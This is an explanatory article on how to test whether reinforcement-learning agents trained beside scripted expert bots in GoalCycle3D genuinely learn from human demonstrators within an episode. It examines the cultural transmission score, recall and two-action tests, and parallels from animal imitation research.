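# Testing whether agents trained with expert bots learn from human demonstrators

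## The agent, the expert bot and the claim to be tested

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and reward. The program in training, or agent, acts in an environment such as a game or a simulator, receives a numerical reward for what it does, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Most such agents learn alone. People and many animals also learn by watching others, which saves them much trial and error, and since at least 2017 researchers have tried to train agents that do the same. They place the agent in a simulated world with a demonstrator, a player whose behaviour the agent can watch and copy. During training the demonstrator is usually a scripted bot, because training needs far more play than people could supply. The claim to be tested is that the finished agent can learn from a human demonstrator within minutes and with no further training.

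Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made this claim about an agent trained in a simulated game, GoalCycle3D. The team released a preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), followed by a revised version in *Nature Communications*, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023). The study is the main example here because it applies most of the relevant tests to one agent. The research dates from 2022 and 2023 and used a small network in a single game, so it is not a guide to the present state of AI.

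Two papers from 2026 continue work on the underlying question. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* keeps the basic design, in which simulated learners train beside a visible expert and are then tested without it. *From Solo to Social Learning* studies language models instead, and finds that agents that can observe their peers do not reliably earn more reward than agents that work alone.

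### Learning in training and learning within an episode

"Learning" can mean two different processes here, and the claim concerns only one. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical connection strengths that training slowly adjusts. According to the supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission*, the best agent trained for more than 300 hours at about four million steps an hour, or over a billion steps in total.

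The weights stay fixed once training stops. A network with a memory can still act differently at the end of an episode (one self-contained run of the game, here 1,800 steps) than at the start, because its internal state carries information from step to step. An agent that has just watched someone go from a red sphere to a blue one can retain that information and use it. The state resets when the next episode begins, so the agent loses that information.

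Conventional imitation learning belongs to the slow process, because engineers collect recordings of an expert and fit the weights to them. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2021) compares it to teaching someone to fish, whereas an agent that has learned how to learn from others could pick up fishing, hunting or swimming as needed. The paper's experiments contain both processes. Agents that trained beside experts in some episodes and alone in others stored skill in their weights, and later did better alone than agents that had only trained alone. The agents also learned on the spot, by taking cues from unfamiliar experts in environments they had never seen.

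Bhoopchand and colleagues claim a strong form of the second ability. They report that, with its weights fixed, the agent scores better in an unfamiliar task because it has watched a demonstrator, and keeps scoring after the demonstrator leaves. They call this cultural transmission. The more general term is social learning, which means acquiring information or behaviour by observing another individual, in this case within one episode. They also claim that the agent can learn this way from people, although it trained only with bots and without human data. Their example of a practical use is a kitchen robot that adapts without retraining when someone moves the spoons or a new chef arrives.

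### The GoalCycle3D task

The game is based on GoalCycle, a flat grid world in which Ndousse and colleagues rewarded agents for visiting identical-looking tiles in a particular order and penalised them for departing from it. GoalCycle3D uses a simulated physical space instead. Each world is a square 16 to 37 metres on a side, with computer-generated terrain that may be bumpy and obstacles that a player must walk around, jump over or crouch under. The goals are coloured spheres. At the start of every episode, the program randomly chooses their positions and the rewarded order, without giving the agent the order.

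The first sphere a player enters always earns +1. Every later sphere earns +1 if it comes next in the hidden order and −1 if not. After a mistake, the player carries on as though the wrong sphere had been its first. Re-entering the sphere it has just left earns nothing. Because the order is a cycle, a player that knows the order can keep repeating it, earning a point at each sphere until time runs out.

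Both directions of the cycle earn reward, so if A–B–C–D is correct, A–D–C–B is too. There are (n − 1)! ways to arrange n goals in a cycle, since the starting point makes no difference. Two of them earn reward, so a blind guess at a whole cycle succeeds with probability 2/(n − 1)!, which is 1/3 for four goals, 1/12 for five and 1/60 for six. Working through the four-goal game step by step gives the same answer. From the first sphere, two of the three others are correct, one for each direction, and then one of the remaining two is correct, so the probability is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

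These odds are for a single blind guess. An agent that keeps track of its penalties can rule out orders. If the two directions of a cycle count as one solution, there are only three candidates with four goals, 12 with five and 60 with six. Finding the order alone is therefore quite feasible in the smallest games but quickly becomes hard as goals are added.

An agent can also score points when it knows only part of the goal order. According to the supplement, a scripted player in a four-goal game averaged 8.6 points by repeatedly visiting three of the goals in the correct order, taking a penalty each time it returned to the first. The full cycle averaged 20.4. A modest positive score therefore does not show that an agent knows the whole order.

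### The bot, the sensors and the training

The demonstrator in training is an expert bot, a scripted player that receives the correct order from the program. It navigates with the game engine's standard path-finding routine and jumps or crouches when it bumps into a low obstacle. The bot is slightly inefficient because it heads for the centre of each sphere when touching the edge would be enough, so an agent can in principle outscore it.

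It matters a good deal that the bot is told the answer. The experts of Ndousse and colleagues had no privileged information and differed from novices only in skill. Ndousse and colleagues report that in earlier experiments by Borsa and colleagues, novices beside a scripted expert did better than novices on their own only when the expert used information hidden from the novices. GoalCycle3D meets that condition because the bot's path contains the solution, which the agent could otherwise find only by experimenting and being penalised for its errors.

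The agent perceives its surroundings through simulated LIDAR, a sensor that sends out rays and measures what they hit. A grid of 14 by 14 rays covers all directions. Each ray returns the distance to the first object it hits and the object's type (terrain, either type of obstacle, a goal or another player's body), plus the colour if the object is a goal. The network's only other input from the environment is the agent's reward from the previous step. The agent has no access to the demonstrator's actions or reward. Human players can see each player's score in a box above that player, but the agent gets no equivalent. It has to infer what it can from the movement of the demonstrator's body, though it can use its own reward to judge whether a route it is following is a good one.

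A general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights. To this the team added five ingredients, which they abbreviate as MEDAL-ADR:

- Memory (M) is a recurrent layer of 512 units that carries information from one step of an episode to the next.
- The expert (E) is the bot itself, present in the training worlds.
- Expert dropout (D) hides the bot from the agent at random moments and brings it back, so that remembering what the bot did becomes profitable.
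- The attention loss (AL) is an additional training objective that makes the network predict where the other player stands relative to the agent. It relies on a position sensor whose readings never enter the network as input, so the finished agent does without it.
- Automatic domain randomisation (ADR) widens the range of training tasks when the agent is benefiting enough from the bot and narrows it when the benefit falls.

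None of these rewards the agent for resembling the bot. Reward comes only from the spheres, so any copying has to emerge because it increases reward. Bhoopchand and colleagues retrained agents without some of the ingredients to find out which ones the ability depends on.

### Rival explanations

An agent that scores well alongside a demonstrator may have learned from it, but a convincing test has to rule out several other processes that would produce the same score.

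The agent may have memorised routes during training, perhaps with the bot's help. Its success would then come from the slow process, and it would be replaying stored behaviour while the demonstrator happened to be present. Randomising the goal order in each episode already makes a stored route unreliable. Probe tasks, a fixed set of evaluation tasks kept out of training, test for memorisation more directly, with goal orders and worlds that vary beyond what training contained. Human demonstrators are a further safeguard, because their way of moving was never part of training either. The team replayed a recording of a person's movements in place of the bot.

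The agent may also solve the task by solo trial and error, since it receives its own last reward. Bhoopchand and colleagues observed this in a small, empty four-goal world without ADR, where an agent late in training began to test orders for itself, settled on the correct one and ran it more efficiently than the bot. A high score in the bot's company is weak evidence that such an agent learned from the bot. The remedy is to measure its solo score, which is what the same agent earns on the same task when no demonstrator ever appears, and to count only the gain over that. The solo score must come from the same agent, because a comparison with a second agent that trained alone would mix differences in the weights with whatever happened during the episode.

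An agent can also collect nearly full reward without retaining anything, by following a few steps behind the demonstrator and touching each sphere after it. This does use social information, and it may be enough for some purposes, but it falls short of the claim. A tester can separate following from recall by hiding the demonstrator partway through the episode and checking whether the score drops, as it should if the agent was only following.

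*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* raises a subtler rival explanation, that the demonstrator's presence might trigger behaviour that doesn't depend on what the demonstrator does. Suppose an agent avoids the spheres when alone, as agents trained without any expert did, but starts experimenting once another player comes into view. It would score low alone and high when accompanied. It could even keep scoring after the demonstrator left, having found the order for itself. Neither the solo comparison nor the removal of the demonstrator would show that the agent hadn't learned from the demonstrator.

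A two-option test, a design borrowed from research on animal imitation, can show whether the agent is copying. Two solutions are equally good, and the demonstrator shows one of them. Here the options are the two directions of the goal cycle. The team chose the bot's direction at random, so an agent that merely became more active in the bot's company, or that habitually went one way, would match the demonstration only about half the time. Wrong demonstrations provide a second check, because an agent that reproduces an unrewarded order is unlikely to have found it by seeking reward on its own.

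Finally, an agent can benefit from what others leave in the world without learning from them. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, studied a Minecraft-like game in which players gather materials and build tools. When an agent used a crafting table, it had placed that table itself less than 10% of the time, whereas choosing evenly among all four players' tables would give 25%. The team attributes the agents' greater success at some of the harder achievements, such as placing furnaces, to shared tools.

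In a separate experiment, however, agents that trained in sight of skilled players averaged 14.44 achievements per episode and agents that could not see them averaged 15.44, a difference well within the margins of error. The skilled players were active in both conditions, so any tables they left were available either way. Hiding the demonstrator while leaving its effects in place is the right control for the rival explanation that agents benefit from what a demonstrator leaves behind. But Ye and colleagues applied it to separately trained agents, so their result bears more on learning during training than on learning within an episode. Leftover objects are much less of a problem in GoalCycle3D, whose worlds contain terrain, obstacles and spheres but no tools for a demonstrator to leave behind.

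## Measuring the gain while the demonstrator is present and after it leaves

To show that an agent learns from a demonstrator within an episode, a tester needs to know how the agent scores with the demonstrator present, how it scores after the demonstrator has left, and what it would have scored alone. Bhoopchand and colleagues get this from three runs of a task, using the same agent with the same weights:

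- In the full run, the demonstrator is present for the whole episode.
- In the half run, the demonstrator is present for the first 900 steps and absent for the remaining 900.
- In the solo run, the demonstrator never appears.

The program removes the demonstrator by hiding it from every player's sensors. This is the expert dropout used in training, but on a fixed schedule instead of at random.

### The cultural transmission score

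The team combines the three runs into one number, the cultural transmission score, or CT. If E is the demonstrator's own score over an episode, and A_full, A_half and A_solo are the agent's scores in the three runs, then

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

Suppose the demonstrator scores 20 points. The agent scores 18 when the demonstrator stays throughout, 14 when it leaves halfway and 2 when alone. The agent's gains over its score alone are 16 and 12 points, or 0.8 and 0.6 of the demonstrator's score. CT is the average of these two fractions, 0.7.

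Dividing by the demonstrator's score makes different tasks comparable. Every player scores less in a larger world because the spheres tend to be further apart, but *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that CT was insensitive to such changes in the maximum score. This made CT useful for steering training as well as measuring its results. Whenever the system drew new settings for the training worlds, it ran one episode of each kind and calculated CT, which ADR used to widen or narrow the range of worlds. For the probe tasks, the team calculated CT for each task and took an unweighted average.

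Bhoopchand and colleagues single out three values of CT. An agent that makes no use of the demonstrator has a CT near 0, because its three scores are about the same. An agent that follows perfectly but can't score alone has a CT near 0.75. It matches the demonstrator's score in the full run, earns half as much in the half run and earns nothing in the solo run, so its CT is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5. An agent that follows perfectly and keeps scoring at the same rate after the demonstrator leaves has a CT near 1, which was the team's goal.

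### What CT cannot distinguish

Very different agents can have the same CT. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* partly acknowledges this, noting that CT does not clearly distinguish perfect following from a mixture of imperfect following and imperfect recall. Neither version of the study calculates how large the ambiguity is, but a little algebra shows it.

Let f be the agent's rate of scoring while the demonstrator is present, r its rate after the demonstrator has left, and s its rate in the solo run, each as a fraction of the demonstrator's rate. Then A_full is fE and A_solo is sE. A_half is ½fE + ½rE, because each half of the episode contributes its own share of the points. Substituting these into the formula gives

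CT = 0.75f + 0.25r − s

This assumes that the agent follows equally well in both halves of the full run, which is only roughly true if it needs time to find the demonstrator at the start. Some examples:

| Agent | f | r | s | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the demonstrator and scores nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solves the task perfectly without help | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows at two-thirds of the demonstrator's rate and retains nothing | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
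| Follows and recalls perfectly, but can earn half the points alone | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Follows perfectly and retains nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows fairly well and recalls fairly well | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and recalls perfectly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

CT weights following three times as heavily as recall, although the claim depends mainly on recall. A CT of 0.75 could come from an agent that stops scoring as soon as the demonstrator leaves, or from one that keeps scoring at 60% of the demonstrator's rate. The difference would matter a lot to someone who wants to show a robot a task and then leave the room.

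A CT of 0 is at least as ambiguous, because an agent that needs no help gets the same value as one that ignores help. In the team's training runs without ADR, CT fell back towards 0 as the agent learned to find the order by itself. CT therefore has to be read alongside the agent's score.

High values are more informative because an agent that only follows cannot outscore the demonstrator, so a CT above 0.75 requires some recall. By the end of training, the best agent reached a CT of 0.85 on the probe tasks with four goals in an empty world, where a replayed human demonstration replaced the bot. If neither f nor r was above 1, then r was at least 0.4 and s was at most 0.15. On average, the agent must then have kept scoring at 40% or more of the demonstrator's rate after the demonstrator left, and earned little in the solo run.

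The same reasoning makes sense of the thresholds the team chose for ADR in its main training run. ADR widened the range of training worlds when CT was above 0.85 and narrowed it when CT was below 0.75. An agent that followed the demonstrator perfectly but remembered nothing would never have got beyond the easiest worlds.

Researchers can remove most of the ambiguity by publishing the three scores along with CT. A reader can then calculate f as A_full/E, s as A_solo/E and r as 2A_half/E − f. In the example with scores of 18, 14 and 2, f is 0.9, r is 0.5 and s is 0.1. The agent followed well but lost nearly half its pace when the demonstrator left, which a reader couldn't tell from the CT of 0.7 alone.

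### Multi-Agent Craftax: a test with almost no room for a gain

Ye and colleagues used the same formula in Multi-Agent Craftax, their Minecraft-like game. A player's score is the number of achievements, out of 22, that it completes in an episode. The demonstrators were not scripted bots but agents that the team had already trained to play well. A new agent then trained beside them under one of three conditions: it could always see them, it could see them for only the first 50 steps of each episode, or it could never see them. The team repeated the first two conditions with an auxiliary loss, an additional training objective that makes the network predict information about other players. The average scores were:

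| What the new agent could see in training | Without auxiliary loss | With auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators throughout | 14.44 | 15.44 |
| Demonstrators for the first 50 steps | 14.68 | 15.12 |
| No demonstrators | 15.44 | not reported |

The demonstrators averaged 15.84. Without the auxiliary loss, CT is ½ × (14.44 − 15.44)/15.84 + ½ × (14.68 − 15.44)/15.84, or −0.056. With the loss, and with the same solo score as the baseline, CT is −0.010. These results agree with the paper's main text, but a table caption in the paper has the two labels swapped. Both margins of error are about 0.08, so neither value differs reliably from zero.

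Ye and colleagues conclude that agents in this game have little ability to learn skills from others, but CT could hardly have been much higher however well the agents learned. An agent that could not see the demonstrators scored 15.44, which is 97% of the demonstrators' score. Even an agent that matched them exactly would have had a CT of only 0.025, less than a third of the margin of error. A fair test needs demonstrators that perform much better than the agent does alone. The bot in GoalCycle3D does so because it knows the goal order.

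CT also means something different here. Ye and colleagues calculated it across separately trained agents rather than from three runs of one finished agent, so it measures whether seeing skilled players during training produces a better agent.

The value of 0.75 also doesn't mean the same thing in Multi-Agent Craftax as it does in GoalCycle3D. Points in GoalCycle3D accumulate at a steady rate, so an agent that can only follow earns about half as much when the demonstrator leaves halfway. In Multi-Agent Craftax, an achievement counts only once per episode, so an agent that copied several achievements early on would keep the credit even if it forgot everything afterwards.

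In the solo condition, the agent could still use any crafting tables that the hidden demonstrators left, which may have raised the solo score and reduced the room for a gain even further.

An agent also has to be near a demonstrator to learn from it, because players in this game see only an area of seven by nine squares around themselves. Ye and colleagues recorded how often agents were within view of one another and found that they stayed close only when the reward encouraged it. That reward also reduced their achievements, perhaps because they explored less and gathered fewer materials. A CT near zero can therefore mean either that an agent learned nothing from watching the demonstrator or that it barely saw the demonstrator. Recording how long the demonstrator was in view would help distinguish these cases.

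### The recall test

Because CT gives so little weight to recall, Bhoopchand and colleagues also tested recall separately. They ran ten consecutive trials of 900 steps, with the demonstrator present only in the first. The world, the goal order and the agent's internal state carried over between trials, so a trial is just a period over which the team added up the score. The whole sequence lasted 9,000 steps, five times as long as a training episode, and the agent was alone for 8,100 of them. The worlds came from the four-goal probe tasks, and the demonstrator was either the bot or a replayed human demonstration.

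The team compared its best agent, MEDAL-ADR, with ME–AL, an agent that had trained with the bot always in view. ME–AL could no longer solve the task in the first trial after the demonstrator left. MEDAL-ADR still solved it and maintained what the team calls a good performance for several trials. The team plots the scores but does not state how quickly performance declined.

This is the study's most direct evidence that the agent retains something. An agent that was only following would have lost nearly all its score at once, as ME–AL roughly did. But the comparison between the two agents has two weaknesses as evidence about memory. First, ME–AL trained without ADR as well as without dropout, so dropout may not explain the whole difference, although the team's comparison of agents that differ only in dropout also suggests that dropout contributes. Second, ME–AL had never been without a demonstrator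 before, so it may have failed because it had not learned to act alone, not just because it had forgotten the order.

It is also easy to overstate how long the agent remembers the demonstration. In a flat world 32 metres across, a bot that ran the full cycle of a four-goal game averaged 20.4 points. Assuming an ordinary episode of 1,800 steps, it reached a sphere about every 90 steps and completed the cycle about every 350. At that pace, a 900-step demonstration covers roughly two and a half cycles, and the next 8,100 steps leave time for about 23 more.

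An agent that keeps going for all 8,100 steps can sustain the behaviour without the demonstrator, well beyond the episode length it trained on. But it has not held a memory for that long without practice, because each cycle it completes can refresh its memory for the next one, much as a person can keep a telephone number in mind by repeating it. To measure how long the memory lasts without practice, a tester could remove the spheres for a few hundred steps when the demonstrator leaves and then put them back in the same places.

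### What can pass for recall

After the demonstrator leaves, the agent still receives its own reward from the previous step, which it could in principle use to work out the goal order for itself. Some evidence suggests that the reward affects the agent's internal state. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes a unit in the network's memory whose activity spikes when the agent enters a sphere. When the agent was alone, the spike was smaller if the sphere brought a penalty.

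Four-goal games make such a search easy for an agent that reasons perfectly from its rewards. If it goes from red to blue and receives a penalty, red and blue cannot be neighbours in the cycle. Only one cycle of four spheres keeps them apart, so the agent knows the order. If it earns a point instead, it can go on to green. Another point confirms that the order is red–blue–green–yellow, while a penalty means that yellow must come after blue. The agent therefore knows the order after visiting at most three spheres and receiving at most one penalty. Over 900 steps, it would score almost the same as an agent that remembered the demonstration perfectly.

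The solo run is the main safeguard against this explanation. If the agent could find the order so easily, it would also score well when no demonstrator ever appeared. A CT of 0.85 on the four-goal probe tasks implies that its solo score was at most about 15% of the demonstrator's, so in most episodes it evidently did not find the order alone and exploit it. This is good evidence against trial and error, but it is not quite conclusive. The CT comes from the end of training, and the team used a separate rule to choose which saved version of the agent to analyse in detail, so the recall results may come from a slightly different network.

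The comparison would be stronger if the solo run lasted as long as the recall test and the tester compared the same stretch of steps in each, because an agent searching alone scores badly at first and better later. For example, an agent might spend the first half of a solo episode finding the order and the second half following it at the demonstrator's pace. Its score for the whole episode would be about half the demonstrator's. If it then scored at full pace in the second half of the half run, it would seem to have gained from the demonstration, even though it would have scored just as fast by that point without one.

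The solo run also leaves open the possibility that another player's presence merely prompts the agent to search. The tester could rule this out by continuing to count points after the demonstrator leaves but no longer passing them to the network as rewards. Without feedback, the agent could not find the right order by searching, so if it still scored well, it would have to be using information from the first trial.

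Setting the reward input to zero would give the network a long series of zeros, which would be unfamiliar because every new sphere in training brought either a point or a penalty. A fall in the score could then result from the unfamiliar input rather than poor memory. It might be better to give the network a reward of +1 for every new sphere, right or wrong. This would look like normal play but contain no information about the order.

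A simpler check requires no change to the agent's inputs. The tester could count how often, after the demonstrator leaves, the agent completes its first cycle without a mistake. An agent with no memory of the order would do this by chance one time in three with four goals and one time in 12 with five. Its reward would not help it avoid the first mistake. Ten perfect first cycles in ten four-goal episodes would happen by luck about once in 59,000 attempts.

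Even then, the agent might not have learned by watching. While the demonstrator is present, the agent follows it, enters the spheres and collects points. After the demonstrator leaves, the agent could just be repeating the successful route it took while following. A tester could check this by holding the agent still during the demonstration and releasing it afterwards. For a person guiding an agent, the distinction would not matter much unless the agent could only watch, for example because there is only one set of tools.

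### A remembered path or a remembered order

Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not show what the agent remembers. It may have memorised a path through the world, or it may have memorised the order of the colours, so that it heads for blue after red wherever the blue sphere is. The spheres stay in the same places for the whole episode, so both kinds of memory produce the same movements and the same score. The agent's sensors detect both the distance and the colour of a sphere, so it has the information it needs for either.

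The difference affects how useful a demonstration is. If someone moved the spoons, a kitchen robot that had memorised only a path would go to the old drawer, while a robot that had learned which utensil comes next could look for them in their new place. The recall test does not show that the agent has this more flexible memory.

To test whether an agent remembers a path or the order of the spheres, the team proposes moving the spheres when the demonstrator leaves but keeping their order the same. An agent that remembers a path should keep visiting the old locations and lose most of its score, while one that remembers the order should slow down briefly as it finds the spheres and then continue as before.

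One version of the test would have two spheres exchange places, and the choice of spheres matters. If the order is A–B–C–D and A and B change places, an agent that keeps to the old path now visits B–A–C–D. It earns a point each for moving from B to A and from C to D, but takes a penalty each for moving from A to C and from D back to B. Its gain per cycle is zero, while an agent that remembers the order can still earn four points. If A and C change places instead, the old path visits C–B–A–D. This is the original cycle in reverse, which earns full reward, so an agent that was only repeating the path would appear to remember the order.

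The test would also need a control in which the spheres move while the demonstrator stays, to show how much of any fall in the score comes from having to find the spheres again. An agent that rediscovers the order after the move could appear to have remembered it. Using at least five goals, or withholding the reward, would make rediscovery harder.

No one appears to have published results from this test for GoalCycle3D or for a similar agent. Two recent works on memory in agents with real or simulated bodies use related methods for other purposes. *MemTransfer* (2026) builds an agent's memory from four demonstrations of a task, then tests the agent from a new starting position. One version of the test also blocks a passage that at least one of the demonstrations used, so an agent could not pass by retracing that demonstration exactly. *HitMem* (2026) comes closer to moving the spheres. In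 one of its tasks, another agent moves a box from beside a television to a sofa before the agent under test begins, so the agent has to search for it. However, this tests memory for places in a changing home rather than what an agent has learned from watching another player.

The closest experiments are in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*. Its simulated learners searched a small grid for rewards, with an expert visible for ten episodes and absent for the next ten. In one experiment, two of the reward locations swapped values when the expert left. In another, the learners' starting positions shifted by one square.

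The study compared learners that all copied by tending to move towards the expert but stored their experience differently. Those that learned only how good each move was in each place did very badly once the expert had gone, even when nothing else changed, and scored below similar learners that had never had an expert. Learners that also built an internal map of where each move leads kept improving after the expert left. They recovered when the rewards changed places, and when the starting positions shifted they stayed ahead of map-building learners that had never seen an expert.

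The same way of copying can therefore leave either a fragile habit or knowledge that survives a change, depending on how the learner stores its experience. This is a good reason to run the test on GoalCycle3D, but the result there can't be inferred from these learners. They kept updating their values and maps from reward throughout the test phase, so some of their recovery was new learning. The GoalCycle3D agent has fixed weights and would have to cope with the moved spheres using only its memory of the current episode.

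## Checking that the agent does what it was shown

An agent can score higher beside a demonstrator, and keep its gain after the demonstrator leaves, without copying what the demonstrator did. It can often earn the same points in several ways. Psychologists who study animals have long had the same problem. An animal that has watched another open a box may open it sooner than one that has not, but imitation is only one possible reason.

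### How a companion can help without being copied

Zentall's *Perspectives on Observational Learning in Animals* (2012) reviews the alternatives, including social facilitation, in which the mere presence of another animal makes the observer more active or less fearful. A rat that explores more in company may find a food lever without copying the other rat. The equivalent in GoalCycle3D would be an agent that starts trying out goal orders whenever another player is in view. Bhoopchand and colleagues found a unit in the network's memory whose activity clearly signals whether the bot is present, so the agent could behave differently in company whatever the bot does.

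A demonstrator can also draw the observer's attention to a place or a type of object, though the observer still has to work out what to do. Drawing attention to a place is called local enhancement. Ducks in a pen may ignore a hole in the fence until they happen to be near another duck as it escapes, and Zentall asks whether a ball rolling through the hole would have the same effect. Drawing attention to a type of object is called stimulus enhancement. A rat that has seen another rat press a lever more readily notices the similar lever in its own cage.

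Another possibility is that the agent is just following the demonstrator. Rats can learn to follow a trained leader to food in a T-shaped maze. Zentall considers this ordinary learning about a signal, because a block of wood pulled along on a string, or an arrow at the junction, could replace the leader. GoalCycle3D training directly rewards this kind of following.

Finally, an observer may learn how the world works without learning what the demonstrator did. Psychologists call this emulation. Chimpanzees that saw another chimpanzee spit water into a cylinder to raise a floating peanut learned to do the same. But chimpanzees that saw a person pour water into the cylinder were just as likely to start spitting, so the animals may have learned only that water raises the peanut.

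An observer can improve after watching a demonstrator without imitating it. In 2001, Huber and colleagues let kea, a New Zealand parrot, watch trained birds open a steel box with three locking devices. According to *Two-action task, testing imitative social learning in kea (Nestor notabilis)*, the observers unlocked the devices more efficiently than birds that had not watched, but they did not imitate the demonstrators' movements. CT also measures how much an observer gains, so a high CT does not show that an agent copied its demonstrator.

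### The two-action test in birds

In a two-action test, some observers watch a demonstrator use one method to solve a problem with an object, and others watch it use a different method. The experimenter then gives each observer the same object and records which method it uses. Both groups have had a demonstrator present and had their attention drawn to the object, so these influences can't easily explain why each group would favour the method it saw.

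Dawson and Foss reported an early version of this check in 1965. Five inexperienced budgerigars each watched a demonstrator uncover a food dish by one of three methods: edging the cover off with its beak, lifting it off with its beak or dislodging it with a foot. Each bird then used its demonstrator's method. If budgerigars were equally likely to use each method, the probability of all five matching by chance would be 1 in 243.

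The result was hard to repeat. Galef, Manzig and Field (1986), in *Imitation learning in budgerigars*, failed at first, then confirmed it with a modified procedure. Mottley and Heyes, in *Budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus) Copy Virtual Demonstrators in a Two-Action Test* (2003), describe the confirmed effect as brief and marginally significant, and list other failed attempts. They suspect the difficulty was partly due to using live demonstrators, because the birds varied their methods and the experimenters had little control over this.

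Mottley and Heyes therefore used video. They showed nine budgerigars, in three groups of three, a bird feeding from a box. One group saw the bird pull a blue stopper up out of the box, another saw it push the stopper down into the box, and the control group saw it feed through the open stopper hole. The observers could remove stoppers while they watched, and they got food whichever direction they used. The rank differences between the groups imply that every bird in the "up" group pulled upwards in a larger proportion of its removals than every control bird, and that every control bird did so more than every bird in the "down" group. The probability of such a clear separation by chance was about 0.004, although neither the "up" group nor the "down" group differed significantly from the controls on its own.

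In a second experiment, the birds watched first and had access to the stoppers afterwards. Mottley and Heyes again found that the birds favoured the direction they had seen. A tester needs to measure an artificial agent both during and after the demonstration, because matching a demonstrator that is still in view requires no lasting memory.

Observers might also move an object correctly only because they remember how that particular object moved. Heyes and Saggerson (2002) tested this in *Testing for imitative and nonimitative social learning in the budgerigar*, using a blue stopper and a black one. Each observer saw a demonstrator remove only one of them. The observers later removed both in the direction they had seen.

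The method also works in the wild, where experimenters can't control which animals watch which. In *Experimentally induced innovations lead to persistent culture via conformity in wild birds*, Aplin, Farine and colleagues (2014) introduced different feeding techniques into separate subpopulations of great tits. The birds could reach mealworms by sliding the door of a puzzle box left or right. According to *Complex foraging behaviours in wild birds emerge from social learning and recombination*, the team installed three boxes 250 metres apart in each of eight subpopulations near Oxford, then introduced birds trained on one of the two solutions.

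Two trained birds per subpopulation were enough to start the spread of a technique, and the techniques persisted as birds conformed to those around them. Groups of wild animals often differ in their habits because of their genes or surroundings, which makes it hard to show that they learned from one another. The experimenters chose which technique to introduce in each subpopulation, which made genes and surroundings much less plausible explanations.

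### The two directions of the goal cycle

Bhoopchand and colleagues believe that they were the first to use this kind of test on an artificial agent. They ran episodes in pairs, with the bot showing one direction of the rewarded cycle in one episode and the opposite direction in the other. The tasks came from their tests of different games, with four to six goals in flat, empty worlds. Over 1,000 trials, 100% of the agent's correct complete cycles went in the bot's direction.

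Following the direction shown rules out enhancement as a full explanation. The bot visits the same spheres in both directions, so an agent merely drawn to them would have no reason to prefer the direction shown. It also rules out a fixed habit of going one way round.

Zentall distinguishes two designs that researchers often call by the same name. In a strict two-action test, both actions have the same effect on the object. For example, Japanese quail watched another quail move a small metal plate by either pecking it or stepping on it, and the observers tended to use the same part of the body as their demonstrator. In a bidirectional test, the object's movement depends on the action, as when a door slides left or right. An observer could learn which way the door should go without copying the demonstrator's action.

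GoalCycle3D is closer to a bidirectional test. The bot walks in the same manner in both directions, and only the order in which it visits places differs. The result is good evidence that the agent gets the direction from the bot, but doesn't show that the agent copies the bot's bodily movements.

Bhoopchand and colleagues define imitation as copying body movement, and say it requires solving the correspondence problem, which means translating the sight of another's movements into movements of one's own. An agent that heads for where the bot has just been can match the bot's direction without solving this problem.

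A test for imitation in this narrower sense could include two equally quick ways of reaching the same sphere, such as jumping over a low obstacle and walking round it, and have the bot demonstrate one of them. But copying the order may be all that matters to someone who wants a robot to do jobs in a certain order.

### What 1,000 matching trials establish

An agent that works out the rewarded cycle for itself and has no preference between its two directions would match the demonstration in half of all trials on average. The probability that it matches in all of *k* independent trials is (½)^*k*. This is 1/32 for five trials, 1/1,024 for ten and less than one in a million for 20, so luck is not a credible explanation for 1,000 matches.

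A tester should count one result per episode when applying this formula, because cycles within an episode are not independent. Suppose an agent chooses a direction at random and keeps to it for five cycles. It will match the bot in all five or in none, so the probability of five matches is 1/2, not 1/32. Ten such episodes contain 50 cycles but only ten random choices, so the probability of a perfect record is one in 1,024. Treating the cycles as independent would put it at about one in 10^15.

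Chance would not explain the perfect record in GoalCycle3D even if the 1,000 trials were 500 pairs and each pair counted only once. But the record does not prove that the agent never goes the wrong way round, because an agent with a true mismatch rate of 0.3% would complete 1,000 independent trials without a mismatch about 5% of the time.

The larger problem is that the formula only rules out an agent that is indifferent between the directions. An agent that follows the bot from sphere to sphere isn't indifferent, and it will match the bot every time even if it remembers nothing.

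The team's measure can't distinguish an agent that only follows the bot from one that remembers the order, because it counts only correct complete cycles. An agent that completes two cycles behind the bot and then wanders aimlessly after the bot leaves would score 100%. So would an agent that completes two cycles with the bot and two more in the same direction alone. An agent that spent the second half of the episode visiting spheres in the wrong order would also score 100%, because the measure ignores wrong cycles.

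In the team's tests of different games, the bot left halfway through the episode. In some six-goal games, where the route crossed itself several times, the agent could follow the bot perfectly but did not remember the order of the goals well. If the two-option test used the same schedule, most of the agent's complete cycles in those games probably came from following the bot.

According to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the agent consistently took the same option as the bot while the bot was present and after it had left. Neither version of the study gives a separate percentage for the cycles after the bot left. If the perfect total covered the whole episode, that percentage must be 100, but a reader can't tell how many cycles it would be based on.

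Other results suggest that the agent completed plenty of correct cycles after the bot left, at least in the five-goal games. The team reports that the agent remembered these games perfectly, which by the team's measure means that it earned about twice as much in the whole episode as the bot did in the first half. The agent could hardly have earned that much without completing correct cycles alone. There is therefore good evidence that it kept to the demonstrated direction after the bot left, although this evidence depends on combining two analyses.

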